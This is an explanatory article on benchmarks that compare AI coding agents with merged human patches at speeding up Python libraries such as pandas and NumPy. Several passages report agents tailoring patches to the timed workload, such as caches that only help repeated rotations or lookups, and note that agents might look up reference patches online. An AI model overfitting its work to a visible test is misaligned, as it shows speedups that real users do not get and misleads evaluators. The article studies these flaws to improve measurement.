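# Testing Language Models Against Expert Engineers on Making Real Code Repositories Faster

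## What it means to speed up a code repository, and how an agent is tested on it

Performance engineering means making an existing program run faster without changing what it does. Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether AI systems can do this on real projects. They take a version of a widely used open-source library in which some operation is slow, give it to a language model that can read and edit the files, and compare the model's changes with those a human engineer made to the same code. *SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 498 such tasks. Such changes can be worth a lot of money. The paper cites work on Google's data centres in which software changes alone brought savings estimated in the millions of dollars.

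### Finding out where the time goes

A repository is the full source code of a software project, with its tests and its history of changes. It has no single running time. The library pandas, which most Python programmers use for tables of data, contains thousands of functions, and each one's running time depends on its input. So engineers time a workload, a script that uses the library in one particular way. A typical workload in SWE-fficiency uses scipy, a library of scientific routines. An untimed setup step draws 100,000 random numbers from a known statistical distribution, and the timed step fits that distribution to the numbers. The script runs the fit 200 times and prints the mean and standard deviation of the last 100 timings.

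Speedup is the running time before a change divided by the running time after it, so 2× means half the time. The change is a patch, a set of edits to the source code that an engineer submits as one unit. On GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, engineers submit patches through pull requests, which the project's maintainers review and either merge or reject. Pull requests about speed often include evidence of the speedup. In one, a pandas contributor counted group sizes in a table of a million random strings, which took 1.21 seconds with the old code and 15.1 milliseconds with the new code, a speedup of about 80×.

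The total time of a workload doesn't show where in the library the time went. To find out, engineers run a profiler, which records how often each function ran, how long it spent in its own code, and how long it spent in total, including the functions it called. Suppose function A calls B, B calls C, and C contains a wasteful loop. All three will show a large total time, but only C will show a large time in its own code. C is then the bottleneck, the part of the program that accounts for most of the running time. Finding the functions that have to change is called localisation, and it matters because the possible speedup depends on how much of the running time those functions take. Deleting a function that takes 10% of the running time gives a speedup of at most 1.11×, while halving the time of one that takes 90% gives 1.82×.

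Guessing how long code will take to run works badly, because a small change to the source can make a large difference. In an example from Scipy Lecture Notes' *Optimizing code*, raising numbers to the power 2.1 instead of squaring them adds two characters to the source, but the time for a thousand numbers rises from 5.7 microseconds to 154, about 27 times as long.

### The usual routes to speed

A better algorithm can make all other tuning pointless. A program that finds duplicates by comparing every pair of records needs about half a million comparisons for a thousand records. With a hash table, which finds an entry in roughly constant time, it needs a thousand lookups. In *How to optimize for speed*, the maintainers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn advise contributors to search the literature before tuning anything, because many hours of work on complicated details were wasted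 when someone later found a simple algorithmic trick.

Sometimes the algorithm is fine but the program repeats work unnecessarily. An engineer can move a calculation out of a loop, or store a result in a cache and reuse it. Caches use memory, and they return wrong answers if the underlying data change and the program doesn't clear them.

Python itself also slows code down, because its interpreter does bookkeeping for every operation. In a loop over millions of numbers, this can easily take longer than the arithmetic. Engineers therefore move the loops that take the most time into compiled languages such as C, C++ or Rust, or into Cython, a dialect of Python that compiles to C. This is riskier than editing Python, and the scikit-learn developers have contributors keep the old Python function in the test suite to check the compiled one against. Moving code out of Python is also common. Shetty,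 Jain and colleagues (2025) count about 60% of the 102 optimisation tasks in their benchmark, *GSO*, as requiring changes outside Python.

The remaining route is to use memory better, which often gives a modest speedup. A pandas contributor made converting a column into a dictionary 1.38× faster by passing along a view of the existing items instead of building a new pair of values for each entry. Real patches combine these routes, so a single patch may both remove a copy and add a cache.

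### How optimisation differs from fixing a bug

Most published scores for AI coding systems come from bug fixing. The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench, pairs problem reports from GitHub with the project's unit tests, which are small programs that call one piece of the code with known inputs and check the result. Some of the tests fail at first because of the bug. According to Hazy Research's *Coding Datasets*, a patch succeeds if those tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), a study of how fast such fixes run, calls this pass-or-fail result a "boolean verdict."

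In an optimisation task, every relevant test passes at the start and must keep passing. The SWE-fficiency dataset on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, retains SWE-bench's two columns for listing tests. The column for tests that should go from failing to passing is empty for every task, while the column for tests that must keep passing has up to 215,000 entries.

Speeding up code differs from fixing a bug in two ways. First, a failing test usually produces an error message that names a file and a line, whereas a slow script gives only a running time, and the agent has to work out which function is responsible and which of the project's tests cover it. Second, a speedup has no natural end point, because code that runs twice as fast might perhaps have run ten times as fast. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-Perf* that without a human reference nobody can tell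 whether code has any room left for improvement. The benchmarks therefore compare an agent's patch with a reference patch, the optimisation that a human engineer wrote and the maintainers merged. *PerfAgent* (2026), which describes a profiler-based method for such tasks, treats this as a stricter requirement than bug fixing, because the patch has to be both correct and fast by an expert's standard.

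Optimisation is in one respect a clearer test than fixing problems reported on GitHub. Those reports are written in prose, and some are too vague to establish what a correct fix would be. Shetty and colleagues argue that a performance test avoids this ambiguity because it specifies both the output the code must produce and the time it has to beat.

There is little left to measure on bug fixing with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human experts checked. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first with 97.00% on September 1, 2026, and Vals AI has stopped running new models on the benchmark because scores have saturated. Memorization may explain some of the high scores. OpenAI, which published the set, called it "increasingly contaminated" in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), meaning that tasks or their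 solutions are in training data. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but scores rose quickly there too. It later reported that the best models had gone from solving 23.3% of the 731 public tasks to 80.3% in eight months.

### The agent and its instructions

An agent here is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands over many steps. The model itself only produces text. Software called a scaffold turns that text into actions, runs them, and returns the output to the model so that it can choose its next step. OpenHands, the scaffold used in most of the published runs, provides a file editor and a command-line terminal. For bug fixing, Vals AI uses a scaffold with only a terminal, so that the score depends as much as possible on the model.

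In SWE-fficiency, the agent starts with the repository as it was just before the engineer's patch, already installed and ready to run. The prompt contains the workload script and asks the agent to make the workload faster by editing the library. The agent may not change the timed function, install or upgrade other packages, or break passing tests. The prompt also suggests steps in roughly the order a human would follow: explore the code, run the workload for a baseline, edit, rebuild if the edit involved compiled code, time the workload again, then find and run the relevant tests. Ma and colleagues allow three hours and 100 actions per task. They withhold the engineer's patch and the list of tests that will later check the agent's work.

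Within those limits the agent can try any number of ideas, but only one final patch counts. Ma and colleagues justify this by comparing it to code review, where maintainers would be unlikely to read several competing versions of the same pull request.

### One task from start to finish

The task pandas-50524 is named after a pull request to pandas. It concerns columns that pandas stores in the format of Apache Arrow, a library with a compact memory layout for tabular data. When a user asks, for example, which entries of such a column are greater than ten, pandas passes the comparison to Arrow, which does it quickly and returns a column of answers. Each answer is true, false, or missing if the original entry was blank.

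The slow part came afterwards, when pandas converted Arrow's answer into its own structure for such results. This structure consists of two plain arrays, one holding the true and false values and one marking the gaps. The old code first converted the answer into an array of NumPy, the numerical library beneath pandas. A NumPy array of true and false values can't represent a missing value, so whenever there was one, the conversion produced an array of general Python objects instead, one for each entry. pandas then had to separate these objects into values and gaps. *Welcoming pandas 2.0* gives the inefficiency of this object representation as a reason for moving text columns to Arrow.

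The engineer's patch changes a few lines in one method. If there are gaps, the new code uses Arrow to fill them with "false", so the conversion yields an ordinary true/false array. It gets the positions of the gaps from Arrow separately and combines the two arrays. The new code creates no general objects, and the workload ran 20.5× faster. Pandas' *What’s new in 2.0.0 (April 3, 2023)* (2023) lists the change as an improvement to Arrow comparisons "when array contains NA" (NA is the pandas term for a missing value).

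Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, edited the same method in the same file. Its patch adds a shortcut for columns with no missing values, which builds the two arrays directly. Other columns go through a branch that the model labelled "slow path" in a comment. This branch also takes the positions of the missing values from Arrow, but it converts the result to NumPy before filling them in, so it still creates the array of general objects. The patch achieved a 2.3× speedup. Ma and colleagues attribute the gain to the shortcut, but the pandas release note suggests that the slow case was the one with missing values. If the workload contained any, the shortcut never ran, and the whole gain came from the other branch.

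The speedup ratio is the agent's speedup divided by the engineer's, so a ratio of 1 means the two are equal. Here it is 2.3 / 20.5, or about 0.11. A comparison that once took 100 milliseconds would take about 5 with the engineer's patch and about 43 with the model's. A reviewer who had never seen the engineer's patch might well have merged the model's, since it passed the tests and more than halved the running time. But it would fail under a pass mark like GSO's, which requires at least 95% of the human speed.

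One task with one old model does little more than illustrate the measurement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest overall score of the fifteen models that Ma and colleagues ran in OpenHands, and the leader, Claude 4.5 Opus, scored about nine times as high. A model can also beat the engineer's patch. A pandas contributor had made the dictionary conversion 1.38× faster, and GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, made it 1.98× faster, which is 1.43 times the contributor's speedup.

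### From single functions to whole repositories

Earlier benchmarks of code speed used short, self-contained programs. PIE, EffiBench and Mercury, all from 2024, compared the speed of model-written functions with that of human solutions on roughly a thousand to two thousand problems each, and ECCO, from the same year, stressed that a faster version must still give correct answers. Models soon did well on exercises of this size. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, cites a 2024 finding that model solutions ran faster than most human submissions on LeetCode, a site for programming practice. He and colleagues objected that isolated functions leave out the larger gains available in real projects, which often depend on changes across several files. Function-level tests also keep the libraries fixed and have the model improve the code that uses them, whereas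 a repository-level task keeps the user's script fixed and has the model improve the library, which is a maintainer's job.

Three benchmarks released in 2025 test agents on speeding up real repositories. GSO, by Shetty and colleagues, has 102 tasks from ten codebases in several programming languages and counts each task as solved or unsolved. SWE-Perf, by He and colleagues, draws on 140 pull requests from nine repositories and times the projects' existing unit tests instead of separate workloads. SWE-fficiency is the largest, with 498 tasks from nine Python libraries. It pairs handwritten workloads with each project's own tests and averages speedup ratios to produce a score.

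## How tasks are built from speedups that engineers already made

Researchers build these tasks by searching the histories of open-source projects for changes that made the code faster, then restoring each project to its state just before the change. The engineer's change becomes the reference patch, so every task has at least one known solution. Nine popular Python libraries alone have nearly 100,000 merged pull requests to search.

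Few of those pull requests are about speed, though, and SWE-bench misses the ones that are because it keeps only pull requests that add tests. That filter makes sense for bug fixes, but a pure speedup changes no behaviour and usually needs no new test. Ma and colleagues searched SWE-bench's tasks for performance-related words and read 50 of the 581 matches. In all 50, the engineer had introduced new behaviour.

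Researchers also need code to time, and the benchmarks differ most in where they get it. SWE-Perf uses unit tests, SWE-fficiency uses handwritten workloads, GSO uses timing scripts that a language model wrote, and a fourth benchmark, FormulaCode, uses timing scripts that the projects' own developers maintain.

### Timing the tests a project already has

SWE-Perf, by He and colleagues, is built from the 12 repositories behind SWE-bench. The team collected 102,241 pull requests and kept the 19,797 that resolved a reported issue, whether or not they added tests. For each one, the team took the versions of the project from before and after the change. They installed each version in its own container, a sealed environment with fixed versions of all other software, and ran the project's whole test suite on it three times.

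Running the tests took a lot of computing. Versions of xarray, a library for labelled arrays, average over 220,000 test cases, and one run can take more than an hour. Many old versions also failed to install or run. He and colleagues got timings for 19,499 of 34,397 versions, which left 4,413 pull requests with timings from both before and after the change.

They then looked for pull requests in which at least one test passed before and after the change, ran at least 30% faster afterwards, and executed code that the engineer had changed. This gave 1,696 candidates. Finally, they timed the tests 20 times each and kept only the candidates whose speedup was statistically significant. This left 140 tasks from nine repositories, less than 10% of the candidates.

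This method's advantage is that nobody has to write a workload. But developers write unit tests to check results quickly, and a test that finishes in a fraction of a second may barely exercise the slow code. The tests in SWE-Perf take 0.28 seconds on average before the change, and the engineers' patches have an average measured gain of only 10.9%. SWE-Perf also selects patches on measured time alone. A bug fix that happened to speed up a few tests would qualify, so some of the 140 reference patches may not be deliberate optimisations.

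### Writing a workload after the fact

GSO starts from commits, the individual changes recorded in a project's history. Shetty and colleagues used a language model and simple rules about the code to flag commits that looked like performance work. According to their published code, the next step is to identify which of the library's public functions each commit affects. The model then wrote tests that call those functions, using the changed files, the commit message and any linked discussion.

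Each test prepares some data, times an operation, and compares the output with that of the old code. The test for NumPy's string replacement downloads a book from Project Gutenberg, adds 1,000 random strings, and changes common words such as "the" and "and" to uppercase. It compares only the shape of the result and its first five entries, so it would miss an error in a later entry. Other tests are much more demanding. One test for llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers, has a 7-billion-parameter model answer prompts from a set of real chatbot conversations.

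Shetty and colleagues ran the tests before and after each commit and kept the commits that gave a significant speedup on several tests. Giving the model the commit's context helped it write useful tests, raising the share of commits that passed this step from 32.5% to 43.3%.

People then reviewed the remaining tasks, removed those with weak tests, and used the size of the change, the number of files and the programming languages to choose a varied and difficult set. They also had a few language models try some early candidates, and removed commits whose speedup a model could match with a trivial cache. The final set has 102 tasks from ten codebases, and most of the tasks need edits in languages such as C, C++, Cython or Rust. The median reference patch edits 108 lines, compared with 6 in SWE-bench Verified, though GSO's patches include some formatting and documentation changes. Because the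 reviewers deliberately chose difficult tasks, GSO is harder than a random sample of merged optimisations would be, which matters when comparing its scores with those of other benchmarks.

Ma and colleagues did the equivalent work by hand for SWE-fficiency, in five stages:

1. They collected 96,457 pull requests from nine Python libraries, all merged by March 12, 2025. They had also considered the other repositories in SWE-bench, but left out web frameworks such as flask and django because few of their pull requests mention performance.
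2. They kept pull requests that contained a word such as "faster", "speedup" or "cache", or had a performance label, and that changed no tests. This left 9,257, from which they also removed edits that only touched comments or documentation.
3. They installed each version in a container and recorded which lines of code each existing test executes. They needed at least one test that runs the code the engineer changed, and 1,041 pull requests had one.
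4. Two of the authors wrote a workload for each of the 1,041, using the pull request's description and discussion.
5. They ran the workload and the tests before and after the engineer's patch, and kept the 498 tasks with a clear and repeatable speedup.

The fourth stage took about 200 hours, or roughly 12 minutes per workload. The annotators first wrote five workloads together to agree on a standard, and later checked each other's work. When a pull request contained its author's timing script, they based the workload on that. They couldn't extract these scripts automatically because contributors time their code in too many ways. One pandas contributor ran a benchmark from the project's collection, another wrote a few lines of new code, and a third read the clock before and after writing a ten-million-row table to a file.

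The rule against changed tests keeps out new features, but it also removes some real optimisations. For example, scikit-learn asks contributors who move a function into compiled code to keep the old Python version in the test suite. Doing so changes a test file, so the second stage drops the pull request. SWE-fficiency probably has a smaller share of these rewrites than the projects' histories do.

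### Can a model write the workload instead?

Writing workloads by hand is the slowest part of building SWE-fficiency, so Ma and colleagues tested whether a model could do it. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model of medium capability, each engineer's patch and the original version of the files it changed. They asked for a workload in the same format as the annotators', with realistic data and a representative use of the library. They then timed each patch on both the hand-written workload and the model's. The hand-written workload showed the larger gain in 76% of cases, and 47% of the model's workloads showed no significant speedup.

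A script can easily miss a speedup if the patch only helps under certain conditions. In the pandas task described earlier, the engineer's patch only helps with columns that have missing values. A workload without missing values would call the right function but show no gain.

These results probably underestimate what models can do. Ma and colleagues note that stronger models would probably narrow the gap, and that Gemini didn't see the pull requests' descriptions and discussions, which the annotators relied on. GSO's higher yield with commit context suggests this information helps.

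The comparison also favors the hand-written scripts because it only covers the 498 final tasks. A task became final only if its hand-written workload showed a significant speedup, so those scripts couldn't fail, while the model's scripts weren't filtered this way. Of the 1,041 candidates with hand-written workloads, more than half dropped out in the fifth stage. Some of those pull requests may not have improved speed much, but some of the workloads may also have failed to show a real speedup. The experiment is good evidence that a single script from a mid-range 2025 model is unreliable. It's weaker evidence that benchmark builders need people to write workloads, since GSO gets usable tests from a model by running them and discarding the ones that don't work.

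### Using the workloads that developers maintain

Some projects already have a collection of performance workloads. The developers of NumPy, SciPy and pandas, among others, time their code with a tool called Airspeed Velocity (asv). They keep the workloads in the repository and update them as the project changes. *FORMULACODE* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2026) builds its benchmark on these collections.

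Sehgal and colleagues searched a database of about 2.8 million GitHub repositories for signs of such workloads and found 766 suitable projects, with 105,074 merged pull requests. They used fixed rules to narrow these to 26,717 pull requests. Among other things, the project had to have at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), the pull request had to refer to a reported issue, and the code had to install. A language model then read each remaining pull request and judged whether its main purpose was speed. They told the model to answer yes in doubtful cases, because later measurements would reveal the mistakes. The model accepted 3,181 pull requests.

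The team next tried to build a working container for each candidate, which is hard for scientific packages with compiled parts. They started with build scripts that had worked for neighbouring versions of the same project. If none worked, a language model wrote a new script and revised it using the error messages. This process produced 1,232 containers for $446 in model fees before the team stopped for lack of resources, so the large drop in candidates at this step partly reflects the budget. Finally, the team ran the workloads with and without the engineer's patch and kept a task if at least one workload got significantly faster. That left 957 tasks from 70 repositories, with an average of 264.6 workloads per task and a maximum of 1,364.

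Having many workloads makes it possible to detect side effects. A change that speeds up sorting might slow down lookups, and a benchmark with one workload per task would never show it. But a patch to one function doesn't affect most of a project's workloads, which may be why the engineers' average speedup is only 1.10× across all workloads in the part of FormulaCode that the team used to test models. The average is 2.64× in SWE-fficiency, where each workload targets the change. The measurements also miss any gain in code that the developers didn't write a workload for.

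Sehgal and colleagues tested models on FormulaCode-V, a subset of 108 tasks, because running all 957 would have cost too much. They chose tasks with large, stable speedups and working unit tests, while keeping a mix of projects similar to that of the full benchmark. They add new tasks to the full benchmark every month so that some are more recent than a model's training data.

FormulaCode's website gives different numbers from the paper. The blog gives 961 tasks, taken from over a million pull requests, while the home page gives 451. The blog also gives 1,472,080 workloads, an average of about 1,530 per task, with a median of 81. The paper's average implies a total of only about 253,000. The difference may be because the website counts a workload once for each set of inputs. The blog's writers tell readers to rely on the paper for accurate information.

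### What the agent gets to see

Task builders also have to decide how much to tell the model. In the oracle setting, one of two in SWE-Perf, the model receives the names of the functions that the engineer changed and the complete files that contain them, and it answers once, without tools. Because the model doesn't have to find the code to change, this setting only tests whether it can write faster code.

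In the realistic setting, an agent works in the whole repository and receives the names of the functions that the timed tests call directly, about 30 per task on average. The slow code may be in one of these functions or in something they call. He and colleagues say they name functions because running a full test suite for every attempt would take too long, and a large repository has too many places where someone could save time. They don't use the tests as the target because a model might then remove code that the tests don't cover.

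In GSO, the agent sees one performance test and the commands for rebuilding the project. The instructions warn against tuning the code for that test's inputs, and the evaluation includes further tests that the agent never sees, so a patch that only works for the visible inputs should fail. Ma and colleagues object that GSO supplies a ready-made check of the output, whereas engineers usually have to find out for themselves what the code should do and which tests cover it.

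In SWE-fficiency, the agent can run any test file but has to find the relevant ones itself. The median task has 7,723 tests that exercise the code the engineer changed, and running everything can take a long time, so the agent has to choose. The weakness is that the agent can see the workload used to measure its speedup, so it can gain by tailoring its patch to that workload. GSO discourages this by using hidden tests.

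FormulaCode's agents see all the workloads and a description of the problem from the linked issues. Issues often mention several possible optimisations, and an agent might pick a different one than the engineer did. Sehgal and colleagues therefore add sentences from the engineer's pull request that state its goal. This makes the task clearer but also reveals which direction the engineer took.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Repositories | What the researchers time | What the agent sees | Average lines edited by the engineer |
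|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 10 | Several model-written tests per task | One of the tests | 232 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 9 | The project's unit tests, about 8 per task | Names of target functions | 131 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 9 | One hand-written workload per task | The workload | 49 |
| FormulaCode | 957 | 70 | The project's own workloads, about 265 per task | All the workloads and a problem description | 38 |

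### Which optimisations get in

All four benchmarks take their tasks only from optimisations that succeeded. They leave out cases where engineers profiled code and found nothing worth changing, where an optimisation was no faster, and where maintainers rejected a patch because the gain didn't justify the extra complexity. An agent in these tests can therefore safely assume that a worthwhile speedup exists, which an engineer looking at a slow program can't.

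Except in SWE-Perf, someone must also have described the change as performance work. *SWE-Opt* (2026) applies this rule most strictly. It only considered projects that put performance labels on their pull requests, and ended up with pandas, scikit-learn and xarray. Keyword searches and language models catch more, but they still favour contributors who mention their speedups. They can easily miss an engineer who makes code faster while reorganising it and doesn't mention speed.

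The speedup must then reappear on the researchers' machines, though it may still not appear on anyone else's. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reran the reference patches on several machines and applied each benchmark's own inclusion rule again. In SWE-fficiency, 411 of the 498 tasks still qualified, compared with 39 of 102 in GSO and only 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf. The study suggests that SWE-Perf did badly because it times ordinary unit tests and accepts gains of just over 5%, which small variations in timing can wipe out. The hours that Ma and colleagues spent on workloads seem to have helped more of SWE-fficiency's tasks qualify again.

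The tasks also come mostly from scientific Python. NumPy and pandas supply 70 of GSO's 102 tasks, and all nine libraries in SWE-fficiency are for data analysis, mathematics, plotting or scientific computing. FormulaCode draws on many more projects, but only those that use asv, which is used mainly in scientific Python. FormulaCode acknowledges that this leaves out web frameworks, distributed systems, embedded software and other programming languages. SWE-Perf includes a few projects of other kinds, such as the code checker pylint, but django and flask yielded no usable tasks.

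Scientific libraries are practical sources of tasks because their users care about speed, their developers record it, and their operations run on a single machine with made-up data. A slow website may depend on a database and a network, which are much harder to put in a container. But relying on scientific libraries makes the benchmarks overlap heavily. GSO, SWE-fficiency, FormulaCode and SWE-Opt all take tasks from pandas, so a model that is good at working with pandas has an advantage on all four. Similar results across them are therefore weaker confirmation than similar results across four independent tests would be.

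## What the engineer's patch stands for in the comparison

SWE-fficiency's full results list an "Expert" above the models with a score of 1.0. Ma and colleagues score models relative to each task's merged patch, so the expert gets 1.0 by definition. *PerfAgent* likewise calls these patches a "human expert baseline". Neither Ma and colleagues nor Shetty and colleagues, for GSO, recruited anyone to attempt the tasks. Both teams chose not to collect information about the patches' authors, who may be core developers with years on the project or occasional contributors. The label "expert" is based on maintainers having accepted the patches.

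### Two different jobs

Many of these engineers had to notice the problem themselves. Ma and colleagues describe many performance pull requests as "opportunistic", with no earlier report that anything was slow. The agent, by contrast, starts with a slow script and the information that it can run faster.

GSO and SWE-fficiency also limit the agent to three hours per task, with each step capped at 20 minutes in GSO and 30 in SWE-fficiency. Nobody knows how long the engineers took. GitHub records when a contributor opened a pull request and when a maintainer merged it, but the time between the two includes waiting for reviewers and excludes any work done beforehand.

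The engineer and the agent didn't have quite the same target either. In SWE-fficiency, the agent can time its patch on the script that determines its score, with the same number of processor cores and amount of memory as in the final evaluation. The engineer timed the code on a different machine, perhaps years earlier. The engineer never saw GSO's model-written timing scripts, but SWE-fficiency's workloads follow the engineer's own script where one existed.

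Engineers also have to consider users with other workloads. One change to NumPy made operations on small arrays faster but added overhead for large ones, and the maintainers merged it because small arrays were a common bottleneck. In pandas, maintainers accepted slower handling of short tables to fix a slowdown on long ones. Ma and colleagues cite these cases as evidence that tuning for a particular workload is normal practice. That seems right, but in each case someone first had to decide which users mattered most. The agent doesn't have to make that decision because the benchmark specifies the workload.

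A patch only has to be good enough to merge, and reviewers care about more than speed. In one GSO task, the engineer sped up the sorting of a pandas index by reworking helper functions that several sorting operations share, and also tidied their arguments and type annotations. o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, instead wrote a faster sort inside the one method that the test calls. GSO counts this as a success. According to Shetty and colleagues, the model's version needs extra memory for a second array and may duplicate code for missing values that other sorting operations could share. Neither drawback affects the score. *SWE-Opt* criticises current benchmarks for measuring running time but neglecting memory.

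### Why use a merged patch at all

Despite these differences, a merged patch is much better than no reference, because it proves that someone could make the code faster, at least where the gain is large enough to measure reliably. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* ran each reference patch three times on each of four types of cloud machine. The patched code was faster than the old code in all 12 runs for 470 of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks and 91 of GSO's 102, but for only 48 of SWE-Perf's 140. For most SWE-Perf tasks, the human patch is therefore weak evidence that the code could be made faster.

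The patch also passed review. Ma and colleagues treat the merge as implicit confirmation that the optimisation was worthwhile and the approach sound, and note that SWE-bench and GSO rely on merges in the same way. This is reasonable, although a reviewer who approves a patch hasn't necessarily looked for a faster one.

Perhaps the best argument for a reference is that it makes different tasks comparable. The engineers' speedups in SWE-fficiency range up to about 249,000×. Suppose an agent doubles the speed of both pandas operations described earlier. On the Arrow comparison, where the engineer reached 20.5×, its speedup ratio is about 0.10. On the dictionary conversion, where the engineer reached 1.38×, it is about 1.45. An average of raw speedups would treat these results as equal, although the agent missed most of the available gain on the Arrow comparison. Shetty and colleagues also found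 that raw speedups differed considerably between the three machines they tried, but their score didn't, because it compares the agent's patch with the engineer's on the same hardware.

The engineer's patch doesn't set an upper limit on how fast the code can run. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* calls it "a diagnostic baseline, not an imitation target". At least one of ten public submissions matched or beat the patch on 384 of 450 replay-valid tasks, so the paper suggests that future benchmarks may need stronger references.

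### When the agent's patch is faster

One of the clearest cases is a GSO task on Pillow, a Python image library. A TIFF file can hold several images, called frames, and the task was to count them faster. Pillow stepped through the file one frame at a time. According to Shetty and colleagues, it decompressed every frame, and the total work grew with the square of the number of frames.

The engineer added a simple check, while o4-mini relied on the layout of the TIFF format. Each frame in a TIFF has a directory of entries, followed by the position of the next frame's directory. The model's code reads the number of entries (two bytes), skips them, reads the next position (four bytes), and repeats until there are no more frames. It never reads the image data, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of frames.

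Shetty and colleagues call this "a fundamentally superior approach", and it should be for files with many frames, such as some medical images. But the test images have only one to five frames, too few for the difference between quadratic and linear growth to matter much, so the measured gain probably comes mostly from doing less work per frame.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, also improved on the engineer's design in a pandas task. The operation looks up many values in an index, and the number of matches isn't known in advance. The old code made room for 10,000 results and added room for 10,000 more whenever it ran out. The engineer made the array grow in larger and larger steps, so it needs enlarging less often. The model's code first counts the matches and then creates an array of exactly the right size. This wastes no memory, but the engineer's version is simpler and changes less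 of the existing code.

The dictionary conversion in pandas is harder to judge. The engineer changed one line and got a 1.38× speedup. GPT-5 mini's patch reached 1.98× but made the method nine lines longer. It converts all the column's values to a Python list in one call, then pairs the list with the row labels. If that call raises any error, the code builds the list one value at a time instead. This keeps the method from crashing but could hide a bug. Ma and colleagues use the patch as an example of the invasive edits that models often make. A pandas maintainer might still want the extra speed, and could ask for a simpler version of the same idea.

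In a task from the plotting library matplotlib, the faster patch is arguably the worse one. The task is to speed up an operation that adds a rotation to a geometric transformation. The old code built a 3×3 matrix for the rotation and used NumPy to multiply it with the existing one. The engineer replaced the multiplication with separate calculations of the six numbers that change, which avoids NumPy's overhead on such a small calculation, and reached a 1.9× speedup. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept the multiplication but stored the last angle and its matrix, so that the next rotation could reuse the matrix if the angle was the same. Its patch reached 2.4×, for a speedup ratio of about 1.3 relative to the engineer's.

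The engineer's version speeds up every rotation, while the model's version only helps when the same object rotates by the same angle twice in a row. Otherwise, the model's version does all the old work plus an extra check. It beat the engineer's version because the workload contained these repeated rotations.

GSO's hidden tests make wins of this kind less likely, but they don't rule them out. In a task about finding rows in a pandas index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the engineer with a patch that stores the results of exact lookups. The test repeats its queries ten times, so the patch can reuse those results. The engineer had instead moved part of the search into compiled code, which made every type of lookup faster.

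### Could the model have seen the answer?

Every reference patch is public on GitHub as a pull request or commit, and later releases of the library include it unless someone has since rewritten that code. A model could therefore have learned the fast version of a pandas method from a recent copy of pandas, even if its training data didn't include the pull request. Maintainers had merged all of SWE-fficiency's patches by March 2025, so newer training data may include all 498.

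Shetty and colleagues gave two reasons in 2025 not to worry about this contamination. The first was that models solved under 5% of GSO's tasks, which suggested that they weren't reciting answers. That argument no longer holds, because *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a GSO score of 41% by April 2026. The second was that a model whose patch is substantially faster than the engineer's can't be repeating it, so the extra speed is a sign of generalisation.

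The second argument works for a case like the TIFF patch, but it doesn't cover many others. A model that reproduced the engineer's patch from memory would meet GSO's 95% pass mark. Even a faster patch could come from memory, because developers keep improving these libraries and the model's training data may include a later version of the same function. A patch can also beat the reference without being a better general solution, as in the matplotlib case.

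A model might also have memorised only which function was slow, or the idea behind the fix, and write the code itself. It's unclear how much this would help. Shetty and colleagues gave o4-mini written plans based on the engineers' patches, including which files to change, and it still solved only 5.7% of tasks on a single attempt. So a 2025 model often couldn't carry out the optimisation even when given the idea, but a stronger model could probably do more with the same plans.

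There seems to be no published test for memorisation on GSO, SWE-Perf or SWE-fficiency. The closest evidence from 2026 is in *SWE Atlas*, a coding benchmark whose refactoring tasks also come from merged pull requests. *SWE Atlas* compared agents' patches with the originals and found much less similarity than word-for-word memorisation would produce. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't rule out contamination. A comparison of code can also easily miss a remembered idea.

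Benchmark maintainers could at least remove suspicious tasks. *SWE Atlas* reports that, for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and left the flagged problems out of its headline scores. An agent with internet access could also look up the patch. Some of GSO's test scripts download books from the web, so its agents may well have internet access.

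### How people do against the clock

A direct comparison would give several engineers the same repository, workload and three-hour limit as the agent. Nobody seems to have published one for repository optimisation. In three hours, an engineer who had never seen the code might achieve a much smaller speedup than the merged patch, while one who had the workload and cared only about speed might beat it. A speedup ratio of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the agent is half as good as an engineer working under the same conditions.

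A reference patch may come from an engineer who knows the codebase well or from one who doesn't, and the difference would matter a lot. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, timed maintainers and outsiders on issues from its own internal repositories. These weren't optimisation tasks, but the setting was similar, and maintainers scored the solutions as they would pull requests. On one issue, the maintainers were much faster than the outsiders, apparently because they knew the codebase. The study suggests that its measurements of AI ability correspond better to the work of a person with little knowledge of the project.

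The best timed evidence on optimisation itself comes from a hiring test described in Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. Applicants to Anthropic's performance team speed up a small program on a simulated chip. About 1,000 people took the original test over a year and a half. They could use AI, and had four hours at first and later two. Claude Opus 4 beat almost all of them on the four-hour version. On the two-hour version, Claude Opus 4.5 tied with the best applicant, who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

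The fastest human solution written with unlimited time was still substantially better than anything Claude had achieved by January 2026, although Claude also improved with more time. Opus 4.5's program needed 1,790 clock cycles after an ordinary session, about the same as the best two-hour human result, and 1,487 after 11.5 hours in a setup that let it use more computation. Newer models may have since closed the gap.

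Hume notes that people typically spend half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem. A three-hour limit on an unfamiliar repository would probably hurt a person more than an agent. The engineers who wrote the reference patches had no such limit, so their patches are closer to the untimed human results. But we can't tell from the hiring test how large the difference would be on a GSO task, because the test uses one small program, with no large library to search and no existing users to protect.

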